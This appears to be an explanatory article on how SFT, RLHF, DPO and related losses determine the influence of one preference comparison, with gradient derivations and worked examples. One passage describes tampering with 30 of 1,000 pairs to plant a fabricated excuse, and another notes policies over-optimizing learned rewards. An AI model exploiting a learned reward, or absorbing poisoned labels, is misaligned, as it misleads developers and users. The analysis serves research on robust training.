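# How the choice of preference optimization algorithm changes the influence of a single training example

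## Three ways to train on a comparison, and what influence means

Preference optimization is a stage of language model training in which developers adjust a model using comparisons. Each comparison consists of two responses to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. This stage comes after pretraining, where the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and it helps turn a model that only continues documents into one that answers questions helpfully and declines some requests.

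Developers can train a language model on the same comparison in three ways. They can have the model imitate the better response and discard the worse one, which is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They can fit a separate scoring model to the comparisons and then train the language model to score well, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Or they can train the language model directly on the comparisons, most often with a loss called Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). This choice partly determines how much one comparison can change the finished model. Annotators make mistakes, and some preference data come from members of the public who may have their own reasons for marking an answer as better, so developers would like to know how much one bad label can change the model.

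### Imitating the chosen response

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), gives an everyday example of a preference pair. A student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response recommends politely acknowledging the delay and supplies a draft with an apology and a blank for the new deadline. The rejected response tells the student to use being busy as an excuse and adds, "Professors have to deal with it."

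Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one (the subscripts stand for "wins" and "loses"). The language model under training, called the policy, is a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over responses, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. It writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. SFT on the chosen response minimizes

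$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) = -\sum_{j}\log \pi_\theta(y_{w,j}\mid x, y_{w,<j}).$$

The rejected response does not appear in this formula, so SFT on the student's pair would give the same result if any other text replaced the rude reply. The label only determines which response the model learns to imitate. Training raises the probability of every token in the polite reply, including both the apology that led the annotator to prefer it and the bracketed blank for the deadline.

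### Fitting a reward model, then training the policy on its own samples

RLHF begins with an assumption about where labels come from. The usual choice, the Bradley–Terry model, posits a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$ for each response and lets the probability of a preference depend on the gap between two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

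If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula from older work on human choice. They add independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each reward and assume that the annotator picks the response with the larger total.

Developers then fit a reward model $r_\phi$, often the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, by making the observed labels as probable as possible:

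$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big).$$

Here training uses the student's whole pair, both texts and the label, but only the difference between the two scores matters. Zhao (2026) proves in the monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* that adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. One comparison can therefore teach the reward model that the polite reply is better than the rude one, but not whether either reply is good.

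Next comes reinforcement learning. The policy should earn high scores without straying too far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from which preference training starts, usually the SFT model. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

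The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the policy and the reference model assign the same probabilities, and it grows as their distributions move apart. The coefficient β (beta) sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

This objective has an exact solution, on which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) built their paper *Direct Preference Optimization*:

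$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x).$$

Substituting the definition of $\pi^*$ into the objective gives $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

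The solution multiplies the reference probability of each response by the exponential of its reward divided by β, so the multiplier is very sensitive to β. Suppose the reference model writes the polite reply three times as often as the rude one, and the reward model scores the polite reply 1 point higher. The optimal odds are about 22 to 1 at β = 0.5 and about 66,000 to 1 at β = 0.1. The same exponential applies to a small error in a reward, such as one mislabelled pair might cause.

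Computing $Z(x)$ is impractical because it sums over every possible response, so developers approach the optimum by trial and error. In each cycle of the standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm subtracts a penalty for drift from the reference. PPO then makes tokens more probable where the result exceeded a running estimate of the expected result, and less probable where it fell short. A clipping rule limits the gain from changing these probabilities a lot in one update.

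The student's polite and rude replies do not appear in that cycle. The pair was used to train $r_\phi$, while the policy trains on its own responses, so the old label affects the policy only through a slight difference in the scores. An RLHF stage can also leave a dataset's comparisons out of training entirely. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained an open model. For the RLHF stage, the team took 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human comparisons. They used the chosen and rejected responses and the labels to analyse the dataset, but not for training. All the rewards came from a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, applied to the policy's fresh samples. The people who labelled the comparisons behind Skywork's model therefore influenced Rufus-Air only through a network that returns one number per response.

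In the standard vocabulary, learning is off-policy when the training texts come from outside the current model, and on-policy when the model produced them itself (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training*). SFT and the usual form of DPO are off-policy, while the second stage of RLHF is on-policy.

### Training the policy on the pair directly

DPO runs the closed-form solution backwards. If every reward function has an optimal policy, then one can write the reward in terms of that policy. For any policy $\pi$, let $h_\pi(y)$ stand for the log-ratio $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, which is positive where the policy makes a response more probable than the reference model does. Taking logarithms of the closed-form solution and solving for $r$ gives

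$$r(x,y)=\beta\,h_{\pi^*}(y)+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The troublesome $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference of their rewards, so $Z(x)$ drops out. What remains is a preference probability written entirely in terms of the policy and the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and fit it to the labels just as one would fit a reward model:

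$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\,\big(h_{\pi_\theta}(y_w)-h_{\pi_\theta}(y_l)\big).$$

The margin $m$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. In DPO, a response's score is β times the log-ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. A reward model's margin is the difference between the two scores it assigns. When the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, every DPO margin starts at zero, even if the copy already strongly favours politeness. The loss falls only as the policy comes to favour the chosen response over the rejected one more strongly than the reference model does.

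DPO uses no reward model and no sampling during training. It updates the policy directly from the words of both the polite and the rude reply. But DPO does not treat the polite reply as SFT does. Lambert notes in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training that the loss depends only on the margin between the two replies, so training can widen the margin while the chosen reply becomes less probable, provided the rejected reply falls faster. Variants such as IPO keep the comparison but change the shape of the loss.

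A pair can also be used twice in a DPO run. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the SFT model as the reference. If no SFT model is available, they first train a reference model to imitate the chosen responses in the preference data, then run DPO on the same pairs. In that case, an experimenter who removes a pair has to decide whether to remove it from both steps.

### When RLHF and DPO should agree

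DPO is derived from the RLHF objective, and in an idealized setting a single pair has the same effect under both. If the reward model and policy can represent anything and both are optimized perfectly, DPO is the RLHF problem with a change of variables, so changing a pair's label changes both solutions in the same way.

Real models are not like that, and *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways in which the agreement breaks. It first assumes that both methods have unlimited data. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy cannot represent the ideal policy, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and in some cases strictly better. If the limitation lies in the reward model, the order reverses. The second case is realistic. The paper cites an earlier OpenAI system that used a reward model with 6 billion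 parameters to guide a policy with 175 billion.

RLHF and DPO also differ when data is limited. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. An estimator that exploits this sparsity learns the reward from $n$ comparisons with an error of order $k\log d/n$, up to minor factors, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. For $k=10$ and $d=10{,}000$, that is roughly $92/n$ against $10{,}000/n$, ignoring constants. The task is designed to favour reward learning, and these errors are averaged over a dataset, so they don't measure the influence of one example. But RLHF and DPO have the same ideal objective, so if one pair moves an RLHF model and a DPO model by different amounts, the cause lies in what the networks can represent, how they generalize from few data, or the path the optimizer takes.

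### Which routes developers use in 2026

Few current models use just one of these methods. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the changes since InstructGPT, which in 2022 set the pattern of SFT, then a reward model, then PPO. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 with six rounds of SFT followed by DPO, using a reward model only to filter sampled responses for SFT. In such a recipe, a comparison can affect the policy through both the filter and the DPO loss. Open projects from the same year, such as Tülu 3, settled on SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards.

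That last method needs no preference pairs. A program checks whether a mathematical answer matches the known one or whether code passes its tests, and the check supplies the reward. The training example is a prompt with a checker attached, and its effect depends heavily on what the policy can already do. Many such algorithms compare several attempts at the same question, so a question contributes no gradient if every attempt earns the same reward. Chang and colleagues gave their model eight tries at each candidate question for a web-search stage, where a language model graded the answers. The model never solved 15.5% of the questions and always solved 31.4%, and they dropped both groups. These runs also often omit the KL penalty, which can remove β and the reference model. The RLHF Book's *Q&A 3* suggests that this is because a checkable reward, unlike a learned one, is not a proxy that the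 policy can over-optimize.

This has become the main approach for reasoning and agent work. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book on reinforcement learning, says that developers in these areas often skip preference tuning entirely. Developers of several 2026 models also use another step without comparisons, which Lambert and Timbers call multi-teacher on-policy distillation. They train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then train a single student model to match the relevant specialist's probabilities for each token in responses the student generates.

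Developers still train on comparisons for tasks where no program can check the answer. RLHF is the last of eight stages in Rufus-Air's recipe, used to make open-ended replies concise and harmless. Chang and colleagues put it last because a learned reward is the easiest kind to exploit, and they chose it over DPO so that the training signal would act on the policy's own responses. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, for a model since superseded, lists human-preference data among the post-training material. DPO remains common in smaller and open projects. Lambert guesses that it leads to a good model but not the best one, and that laboratories with enough engineers use other methods.

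*Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small model, illustrates how little a single pair contributes to a modern DPO run. Training made one pass over 17,920 pairs in 140 updates of 128 pairs each, so each pair was used in only one update. The report's β of 5 is far larger than the values in the worked example above, but its loss averages log-probabilities over the tokens of a response instead of summing them. For two responses of 100 tokens each, this is equivalent to a β of 0.05 with summed log-probabilities.

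### What counts as influence

The influence of a training example is the change in the trained policy caused by adding, removing or relabelling that example. This definition does not specify how to measure the change or what to compare the trained model with. One could measure the probability of the polite reply to the student's question, the tone of the model's answers to other students, or a benchmark score. Researchers have made different choices, so "influence" refers to at least five quantities.

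- The push of one gradient step. Take the model at some moment in training, compute the update that a single pair would produce, and record its size or its effect on chosen probabilities. This is cheap and exact, but it describes one moment, and later steps can reinforce the push or undo it.
- The leave-one-out change. Train once with the pair and once without it, holding everything else fixed, and compare the results. This comes closest to the definition. It costs a full training run per example, and with thousands of pairs the difference can vanish in the variation between runs, so researchers often estimate it with influence functions, which use gradients in place of retraining.
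- The effect of a label flip. Swap chosen and rejected, then retrain. For a reward model or DPO the pair now pulls in the opposite direction, so a flip usually does more than a removal. For SFT it does something else: a text that would have played no part in training becomes a text to imitate.
- The share of corrupted data needed to change behaviour. Experimenters alter 1% of the pairs, then 5%, and look for the point at which the model misbehaves. The result belongs to a group of examples and cannot simply be divided by their number. It also depends on whether the corrupted pairs were random or an adversary picked them.
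- Recovery or detection afterwards. Someone with access to the finished model tries to extract the text of a pair, or to tell whether the pair was in the training data. Success shows that the example left a trace, which need not matter for anything the model does in ordinary use.

Even within one method, an example can push the policy during training yet make little difference to the final model. If a dataset has 1,000 nearly identical comparisons that all favour polite emails to professors, each pushes the policy about as hard as the others on the first step. But removing any one and retraining would hardly change the model, because the other 999 train the same behaviour.

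The ranking of methods can also change with the test of influence. Suppose one of the chosen replies contains an unusual course code. SFT trains the policy to produce that code token by token, and with enough passes over the data the model may repeat it when prompted. RLHF trains only the reward model on that reply. The policy would have to produce the code by chance while sampling before any score could reinforce it, so an attempt to recover the code from the policy will probably fail. By that test, SFT gives the example more influence.

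Suppose instead that someone tampers with 30 of the 1,000 pairs, so that in each the chosen reply blames a family illness, an excuse found nowhere else in the data. A policy that imitates the chosen replies faithfully will use the excuse about 3% of the time. A reward model trained on these pairs may give the excuse a high reward, because it wins all 30 comparisons in which it appears. Reinforcement learning with a small β can then make the policy use the excuse habitually instead of occasionally, for students and perhaps for employees writing to their managers. Measured by the share of corrupted data needed to change behaviour, RLHF is the more sensitive method here, even though the policy never trained on any of the 30 replies. DPO trains on the words of the pair, as SFT does, but also fits a reward-like margin that can carry over to other prompts, so its sensitivity on either test is hard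 to predict without experiments.

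## The gradient of a single comparison under each loss

The change in the parameters $\theta$ from one gradient step is the easiest to calculate of the five quantities called influence. A step on a single example subtracts $\eta\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$ from $\theta$, where the gradient $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$ is the rate at which the loss rises with each parameter and the learning rate $\eta$ scales the step.

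For SFT, reward models and the direct preference methods, the downhill step $-\nabla\mathcal{L}$ is a direction multiplied by a single number, the weight, which sets how far the step goes. When the policy is being trained, the direction comes from $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the parameter change that raises the log-probability of response $y$ fastest.

### SFT

$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=1\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

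The weight is 1 for every example throughout training, but the vector it multiplies shrinks as the response becomes more likely. A language model computes a score for each possible next token and converts the scores to probabilities. A small increase in the correct token's score raises its log-probability by $1-p$ times that increase, where $p$ is the token's current probability. That factor is 0.8 for a token with probability 0.2, and 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99. Most of the SFT gradient on the polite email therefore comes from tokens to which the model gave low probability, such as an unusual course code, and little comes from a stock greeting.

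A long response usually has a low probability as a whole, even when each of its tokens is likely. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 95%, the full response has a probability of about 0.6%, and every token still contributes some gradient.

### DPO, IPO and the hinge loss

The derivative of DPO's loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to the margin is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is frozen, so it adds nothing to the gradient of $m$, and the step is

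$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\beta\,\sigma(-m)\cdot g,\qquad g=\nabla_\theta\big(h_{\pi_\theta}(y_w)-h_{\pi_\theta}(y_l)\big).$$

The direction $g$ equals the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability minus the gradient of the rejected response's, so it pushes the first up and the second down. If both replies to the student start with the same greeting, the gradients of those shared tokens cancel exactly, whereas SFT would train on the greeting.

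*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) places DPO in a family of losses $f(m)$, where $f$ is any suitable function of the margin $m$. The step is $-f'(m)\,\beta\, g$, so every loss in the family moves the policy along the same line for a given pair, and only the weight $-f'(m)$ differs. A logistic $f$ gives DPO, a squared one gives IPO, and a hinge gives the comparison part of SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration).

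IPO is usually written with the unscaled gap between the two log-ratios, $\rho=h_{\pi_\theta}(y_w)-h_{\pi_\theta}(y_l)$, so that $m=\beta\rho$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\Big(\rho-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad -\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=2\Big(\frac{1}{2\beta}-\rho\Big)\cdot g.$$

At β = 0.1, IPO's target gap is 5, so at the target the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one are 148 times what they were under the reference model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) recounts that IPO's inventors worried that DPO had lost a source of regularization by not learning a separate reward model, and could converge to a policy that always gives the same answer.

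Published versions of IPO scale the loss differently. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) moves β inside the square, which multiplies every gradient by β² but doesn't change the target gap. Tang and colleagues' version doubles the target gap, to 10 at β = 0.1. The same β may therefore have different effects in different IPO experiments.

The hinge loss is $\max(0,\ \delta-m)$. Its weight is constant until the margin reaches the threshold δ, and zero afterwards.

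The table gives the weight $-f'(m)$ for each loss, before multiplication by β. It uses Tang and colleagues' scaling, which puts both the hinge threshold and the IPO target at a margin of 1.

| Margin | DPO, $\sigma(-m)$ | Hinge | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 1 | 12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0 | −2 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0 | −8 |

Under DPO, a pair with a margin of 5 has about one seventy-fifth the weight of a pair at zero. A pair at −5, where the model has come to favour the rejected response, has nearly twice the weight of a pair at zero, and no pair can have more than twice. Under IPO, the weight has no upper limit. It grows in proportion to the distance below the target margin and turns negative above the target, so training reduces the margin of a pair that has overshot.

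A mislabelled pair tends to move towards the top row during training. Suppose 999 of 1,000 pairs favour polite emails and one has its label swapped. Training on the 999 makes the swapped pair's margin increasingly negative. If the 999 reach a margin of 5 and the swapped pair reaches −5, DPO gives the swapped pair about 13% of the total weight, though it is 0.1% of the data. If the 999 have all passed the hinge threshold, the hinge loss gives the swapped pair all the weight.

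All three losses are convex, so the weight on a pair never rises as its margin rises. Any convex loss therefore gives a pair that contradicts the model at least as much weight as a pair the model has already learned.

Removing a pair and flipping its label also have different effects on the DPO gradient. Removing a pair takes away its weight of $\sigma(-m)$. Flipping it takes away that weight and adds a weight of $\sigma(m)$ in the opposite direction. The two weights sum to 1, so a flip changes the gradient by exactly $\beta g$ at any margin. For a pair at a margin of 5, that is about 150 times the effect of a removal. In SFT, a flip replaces $\nabla\log\pi(y_w)$ with $\nabla\log\pi(y_l)$, which changes the gradient by $g$. At the same parameters, a flip therefore shifts the SFT and DPO gradients in the same direction, and at β = 0.1 the SFT shift is ten times larger, before allowing for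 different learning rates.

The choice among these three losses hardly matters at the first step. Every margin starts at zero, so each loss gives every pair the same weight, and the three updates differ only by a constant factor. Common optimizers such as AdamW largely cancel that factor because they divide each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. The losses weight pairs differently only once the margins have spread out.

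The weight matters later in training. Rafailov and colleagues tried DPO without it, so that every pair always counted equally, and found that the model could degenerate. But the weight's exact shape may matter less for overall quality. Tang and colleagues trained summarization models with six losses from the family, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the ground truth. The losses reached similar peak quality at a similar distance from the reference model, though the squared loss did best at a β of about 1 and most of the others at about 10. This result concerns average quality, so it doesn't show that the losses respond alike to a single mislabeled pair.

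Two experiments that both report using SLiC can differ in whether a pair still moves the policy once it has been learned, because the name covers different losses. The original version, in *SLiC-HF* (2023), adds an SFT term to the hinge to keep the policy near its starting point. *3D-Properties* (2024) derives the gradient for a version with an SFT term of weight η on the chosen response and no reference model in the hinge. Below the hinge threshold, the chosen response has a weight of 1 + η and the rejected one a weight of 1. Above it, the weights are η and zero, so the pair still acts as a weak SFT example. *BPO* (2024) and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which points to a ready-made option in the TRL training library, give a SLiC loss with a reference model and no SFT term, so a pair above the threshold has no gradient.

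### The reward model

$$-\nabla_\phi\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}=\sigma\big(-(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))\big)\cdot\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y_w)-\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y_l)\big]$$

This is the same logistic weight as in DPO, so the DPO column of the table applies here too. But the step on the student's pair updates the reward model's parameters $\phi$ and does not change the policy. Reinforcement learning later updates the policy in the direction $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for a sampled response $y$, not in the direction $g$. A comparison with a weight of 0.99 in reward modelling may later have a large effect on the policy or none, depending on which responses the policy samples.

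The same margin also requires different amounts of change in the two methods. A reward model reaches a margin of 5 when its two scores differ by 5. With β = 0.1, a DPO policy must shift the gap between two log-probabilities by 50, or half a unit per token if the whole shift falls on one 100-token response. DPO margins probably grow more slowly as a result, and if so, most pairs in a short run keep weights near 0.5.

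### KTO

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) drops the pairing. It takes single responses marked desirable or undesirable, and its loss borrows the S-shaped curve with which Kahneman and Tversky described how people value gains and losses. As defined by Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, the loss for one response, up to a constant, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\begin{cases}-\lambda_D\,\sigma(s) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\ -\lambda_U\,\sigma(-s) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}\qquad s=\beta\big(h_{\pi_\theta}(y)-z_0\big).$$

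The baseline $z_0$ estimates how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference model. In practice, the algorithm matches prompts with responses from other examples in the same small batch and averages their log-ratios, with a floor of zero. An example's weight therefore depends a little on its neighbours in the batch. Training treats $z_0$ as a constant, so the step is

$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\pm\lambda\,\beta\,\sigma(s)\,\sigma(-s)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

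with a plus sign for desirable responses and a minus sign for undesirable ones. The product $\sigma(s)\sigma(-s)$ is 0.25 at $s=0$, about 0.1 at 2 or −2, and 0.007 at 5 or −5. It falls off on both sides, which no convex loss allows. If the policy has moved strongly against a response marked desirable, KTO all but ignores that response, where DPO would give a pair with a margin of −5 nearly full weight.

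Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against wrong labels, since a desirable response with a very low score may simply be mislabelled. They warn that KTO can also give little weight to examples that are hard but correct, and so underfit. To test the shape, they replaced the S-curve with $\log\sigma$, which gives a one-sided weight like DPO's. On one model, accuracy fell from 53.5% to 42.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 52.6% to 43.2% on a collection of reasoning tasks. This is decent evidence that the shape affected this model's abilities, but the data contained no planted errors, so the drop may not come from mislabelled examples.

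The coefficients λ can affect a single example's weight more than the curve does. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend raising λ for whichever kind of response is scarce. When they discarded 90% of the desirable responses in one experiment, they set $\lambda_D$ to 13.33, which gave each remaining desirable response over 13 times its usual weight.

### Changing the weights on purpose

If DPO gives its largest weights to the pairs most likely to be wrong, one could reduce those weights and keep the rest of the method. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, do this by multiplying DPO's loss by $p^\gamma$, where $p=\sigma(m)$ is the probability the model assigns to the label. The weight, again before multiplication by β, becomes

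$$\sigma(-m)\,p^{\gamma}\,(1+\gamma\log p).$$

At the setting Liu and colleagues use, γ = 0.05, the weight is about 0.58 at a margin of −5, 0.47 at 0, 0.12 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. It peaks at roughly 0.7, near a margin of −2, so moderately misranked pairs still have the most weight. They describe a bell curve that gives the most weight to pairs with margins near zero and shifts attention towards pairs the model already ranks correctly, but the effect appears to be milder. FocalPO mainly reduces the weight of the most badly misranked pairs, and correctly ranked pairs gain only relative to them.

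FocalPO's modest change came with higher scores than DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with a fixed set of its own. FocalPO's length-adjusted win rate was 54.7% against DPO's 48.2% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and 22.5% against 20.6% on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Shifting emphasis towards misranked pairs instead gave worse results than DPO.

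A method that ignores contradictory examples more does not always score higher. KTO ignores them far more thoroughly but scored only 33.1% and 14.9% in the same comparison, although it beat DPO on GSM8K for both models. These methods differ in several ways at once, so benchmark averages cannot isolate the effect of the weight on contradictory pairs.

*SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives each pair its own β. The researchers had three language models rate the size and certainty of the difference between the two responses in each of 59,960 pairs, then mapped the ratings to a β between 0.03 and 0.3. β would be high for a pair whose responses differ by a clear factual error and low for one whose responses differ on a debatable matter of style.

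He and colleagues prove that giving each pair its own β is not the same as multiplying each pair's loss by a constant, because β appears twice in the weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\rho)$, where ρ is the log-ratio gap. On the first step, a pair with β = 0.3 has ten times the weight of a pair with β = 0.03, but its weight also shrinks sooner as ρ grows. Once ρ reaches 20, the high-β pair's weight is 0.0007 and the low-β pair's is 0.011, about 14 times larger. A pair with a large β therefore has a strong effect at first but stops moving the policy sooner, which is consistent with β's role of keeping the policy near the reference model.

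The benefit is uncertain. The best SP²DPO configuration beat DPO with a tuned global β on two of four models in length-adjusted win rate, by 1.07 and 0.10 percentage points, and lost on the other two. He et al. chose those configurations using the same metric. Their recommended default, which pools all three judges, scored slightly below tuned DPO on all three models for which they report it. It beat randomly assigned βs on all three, so the judges' ratings carried some useful information.

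### Weight and direction as sources of variation

The weight can vary widely between pairs, and so can the direction $g$, which depends on the prompt and both texts. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, split the variance of the DPO gradient into these two sources. Write $w=\sigma(-m)$ and leave out the constant β. If $w$ and $g$ are independent across pairs, then

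$$\mathrm{Var}[wg]=\mathbb{E}[w]^2\,\mathrm{Var}[g]+\mathbb{E}\big[\|g\|^2\big]\,\mathrm{Var}[w],$$

where the variance of a vector is the sum of the variances of its entries. Independence holds only approximately, and Li and colleagues put the leftover terms at under 8% of the total in their experiments.

Li and colleagues argue that complex prompts drive the directional term and that closely matched responses drive the weighting term. To check, they trained a model with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and sorted the pairs into a three-by-three grid. The axes were prompt complexity, measured by how much the perplexity of ten sampled answers varied, and the gap between a judge's scores for the two responses. Gradient variance was 2.7 to 3.2 times as high for complex prompts as for simple ones, and 1.7 to 2.0 times as high for pairs labelled high on the second axis as for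 pairs labelled low. The cell labelled high on both axes had 5.4 times the variance of the cell labelled low on both. If "high" on the second axis means a large score gap, as their definition suggests, clearer preferences had noisier gradients, which contradicts their argument. However, their grid ranks the clearest pairs lowest, and the result supports their argument only if the labels refer to those ranks.

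The experiment measured how much whole gradients varied in each cell but did not measure the two terms separately, so it supports the claim that both axes matter better than it supports the explanation. Under the logistic formula, margins between −1 and 1 give weights between 0.27 and 0.73. This conflicts with Li and colleagues' statement that ambiguous pairs have margins near zero, which makes the weight vary between almost 0 and almost 1. At the start of training, when every margin is zero, the weighting term is also zero and all the variation between pairs comes from direction.

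### From one step to a finished model

A large weight doesn't guarantee that training will correct a pair. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found, as Liu and colleagues summarize it, that DPO rarely fixes misranked pairs despite the emphasis its gradient places on them. Part of the reason may be that the weight depends on the margin, which measures change since the reference model rather than which reply is more likely. Suppose the reference model considers the rude reply 3,000 times as likely as the polite one. The pair still starts with a margin of zero and a weight of 0.5, just like a pair the model already ranks correctly. IPO at β = 0.1 would stop pushing once the polite reply's likelihood relative to the rude one had risen 148-fold, which would leave the rude reply about 20 times as likely.

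Small weights can also add up. Imagine training on one pair alone, with the length of $g$ held constant. Under DPO the margin then grows according to

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=c\,\sigma(-m),\qquad\text{so}\qquad m+e^{m}=1+ct,$$

where $c$ collects the constants. Reaching a margin of 2 takes about 8 units of time (with $c=1$), and reaching 5 takes about 152. The margin slows down but never stops. Under IPO in the table's scaling, the margin comes within 1% of its target after 2.3 units and then stays there. Where each loss would eventually settle is a separate calculation from the size of any one step. In a run that uses each pair only once, any further push in the same direction has to come from similar pairs.

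The order of the pairs also matters. Li and colleagues trained models on the same UltraFeedback pairs in nine stages, either assigning pairs to stages at random or moving from easy to hard along both axes of their grid. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, the random order averaged 8.08 and the easy-to-hard order 8.48, with standard deviations of about 0.05 across five runs. Their procedure also replaced the reference model whenever the policy drifted too far from it, so the order could change the reference used to measure each margin. Each pair had the same text, label and gradient at the starting parameters in both sets of runs.

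## How far one label moves the exact solution

For a small enough problem, one can calculate exactly where training would leave the policy, then change one label and calculate it again.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model produces each half the time, 100 annotators each compare them once, and β is 0.1. Suppose also that the policy can assign any probability P(A) to A, and that every method reaches the exact optimum of its objective.

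### One flipped vote in a hundred

Let $n$ be the number of comparisons and $p$ the share that A wins. SFT trains on the winner of each comparison and therefore minimizes $-np\log P(A)-n(1-p)\log P(B)$. The minimum is at $P(A)=p$, so SFT reproduces the vote shares.

DPO works with the margin. Since the reference model is even, the margin in favour of A is $m=\beta\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$, and the loss is $-np\log\sigma(m)-n(1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$. This is smallest where $\sigma(m)=p$, so

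$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Fully optimized RLHF reaches the same solution. The reward model fits the votes best when the gap between its two rewards is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the optimal policy divides that gap by β. Both methods therefore raise the odds of the vote to the power 1/β, which is 10 here.

When A has 50 of 100 votes, every method gives P(A) = 0.50. If one annotator's label flips to A, SFT rises to 0.51, while DPO and RLHF both rise to about 0.60, a change about ten times as large. When A has 60 votes, SFT gives 0.60, and DPO and RLHF give about 0.983. If one label then flips away from A, SFT falls to 0.59 and the other two fall to about 0.974, a slightly smaller change than SFT's.

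The reason is that probabilities near 1 have little room to move. The log-odds, $\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$, don't have this limit. A flip changes $p$ by $1/n$, and the slope of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is $\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$, so one flip shifts the log-odds by about

$$\frac{1}{\beta\,n\,p(1-p)}\ \text{ for DPO and RLHF},\qquad \frac{1}{n\,p(1-p)}\ \text{ for SFT}.$$

At β = 0.1, one flipped label shifts the log-odds ten times as far under DPO as under SFT, whatever the vote share. Whether log-odds or probability is the more useful measure depends on what one is worried about. If B is a harmful answer, reducing A's votes from 60 to 59 raises B's frequency from 1.7% to 2.6% under DPO, an increase of half. Under SFT, B's frequency rises from 40% to 41%, which is a small change, but the policy was already writing B far too often.

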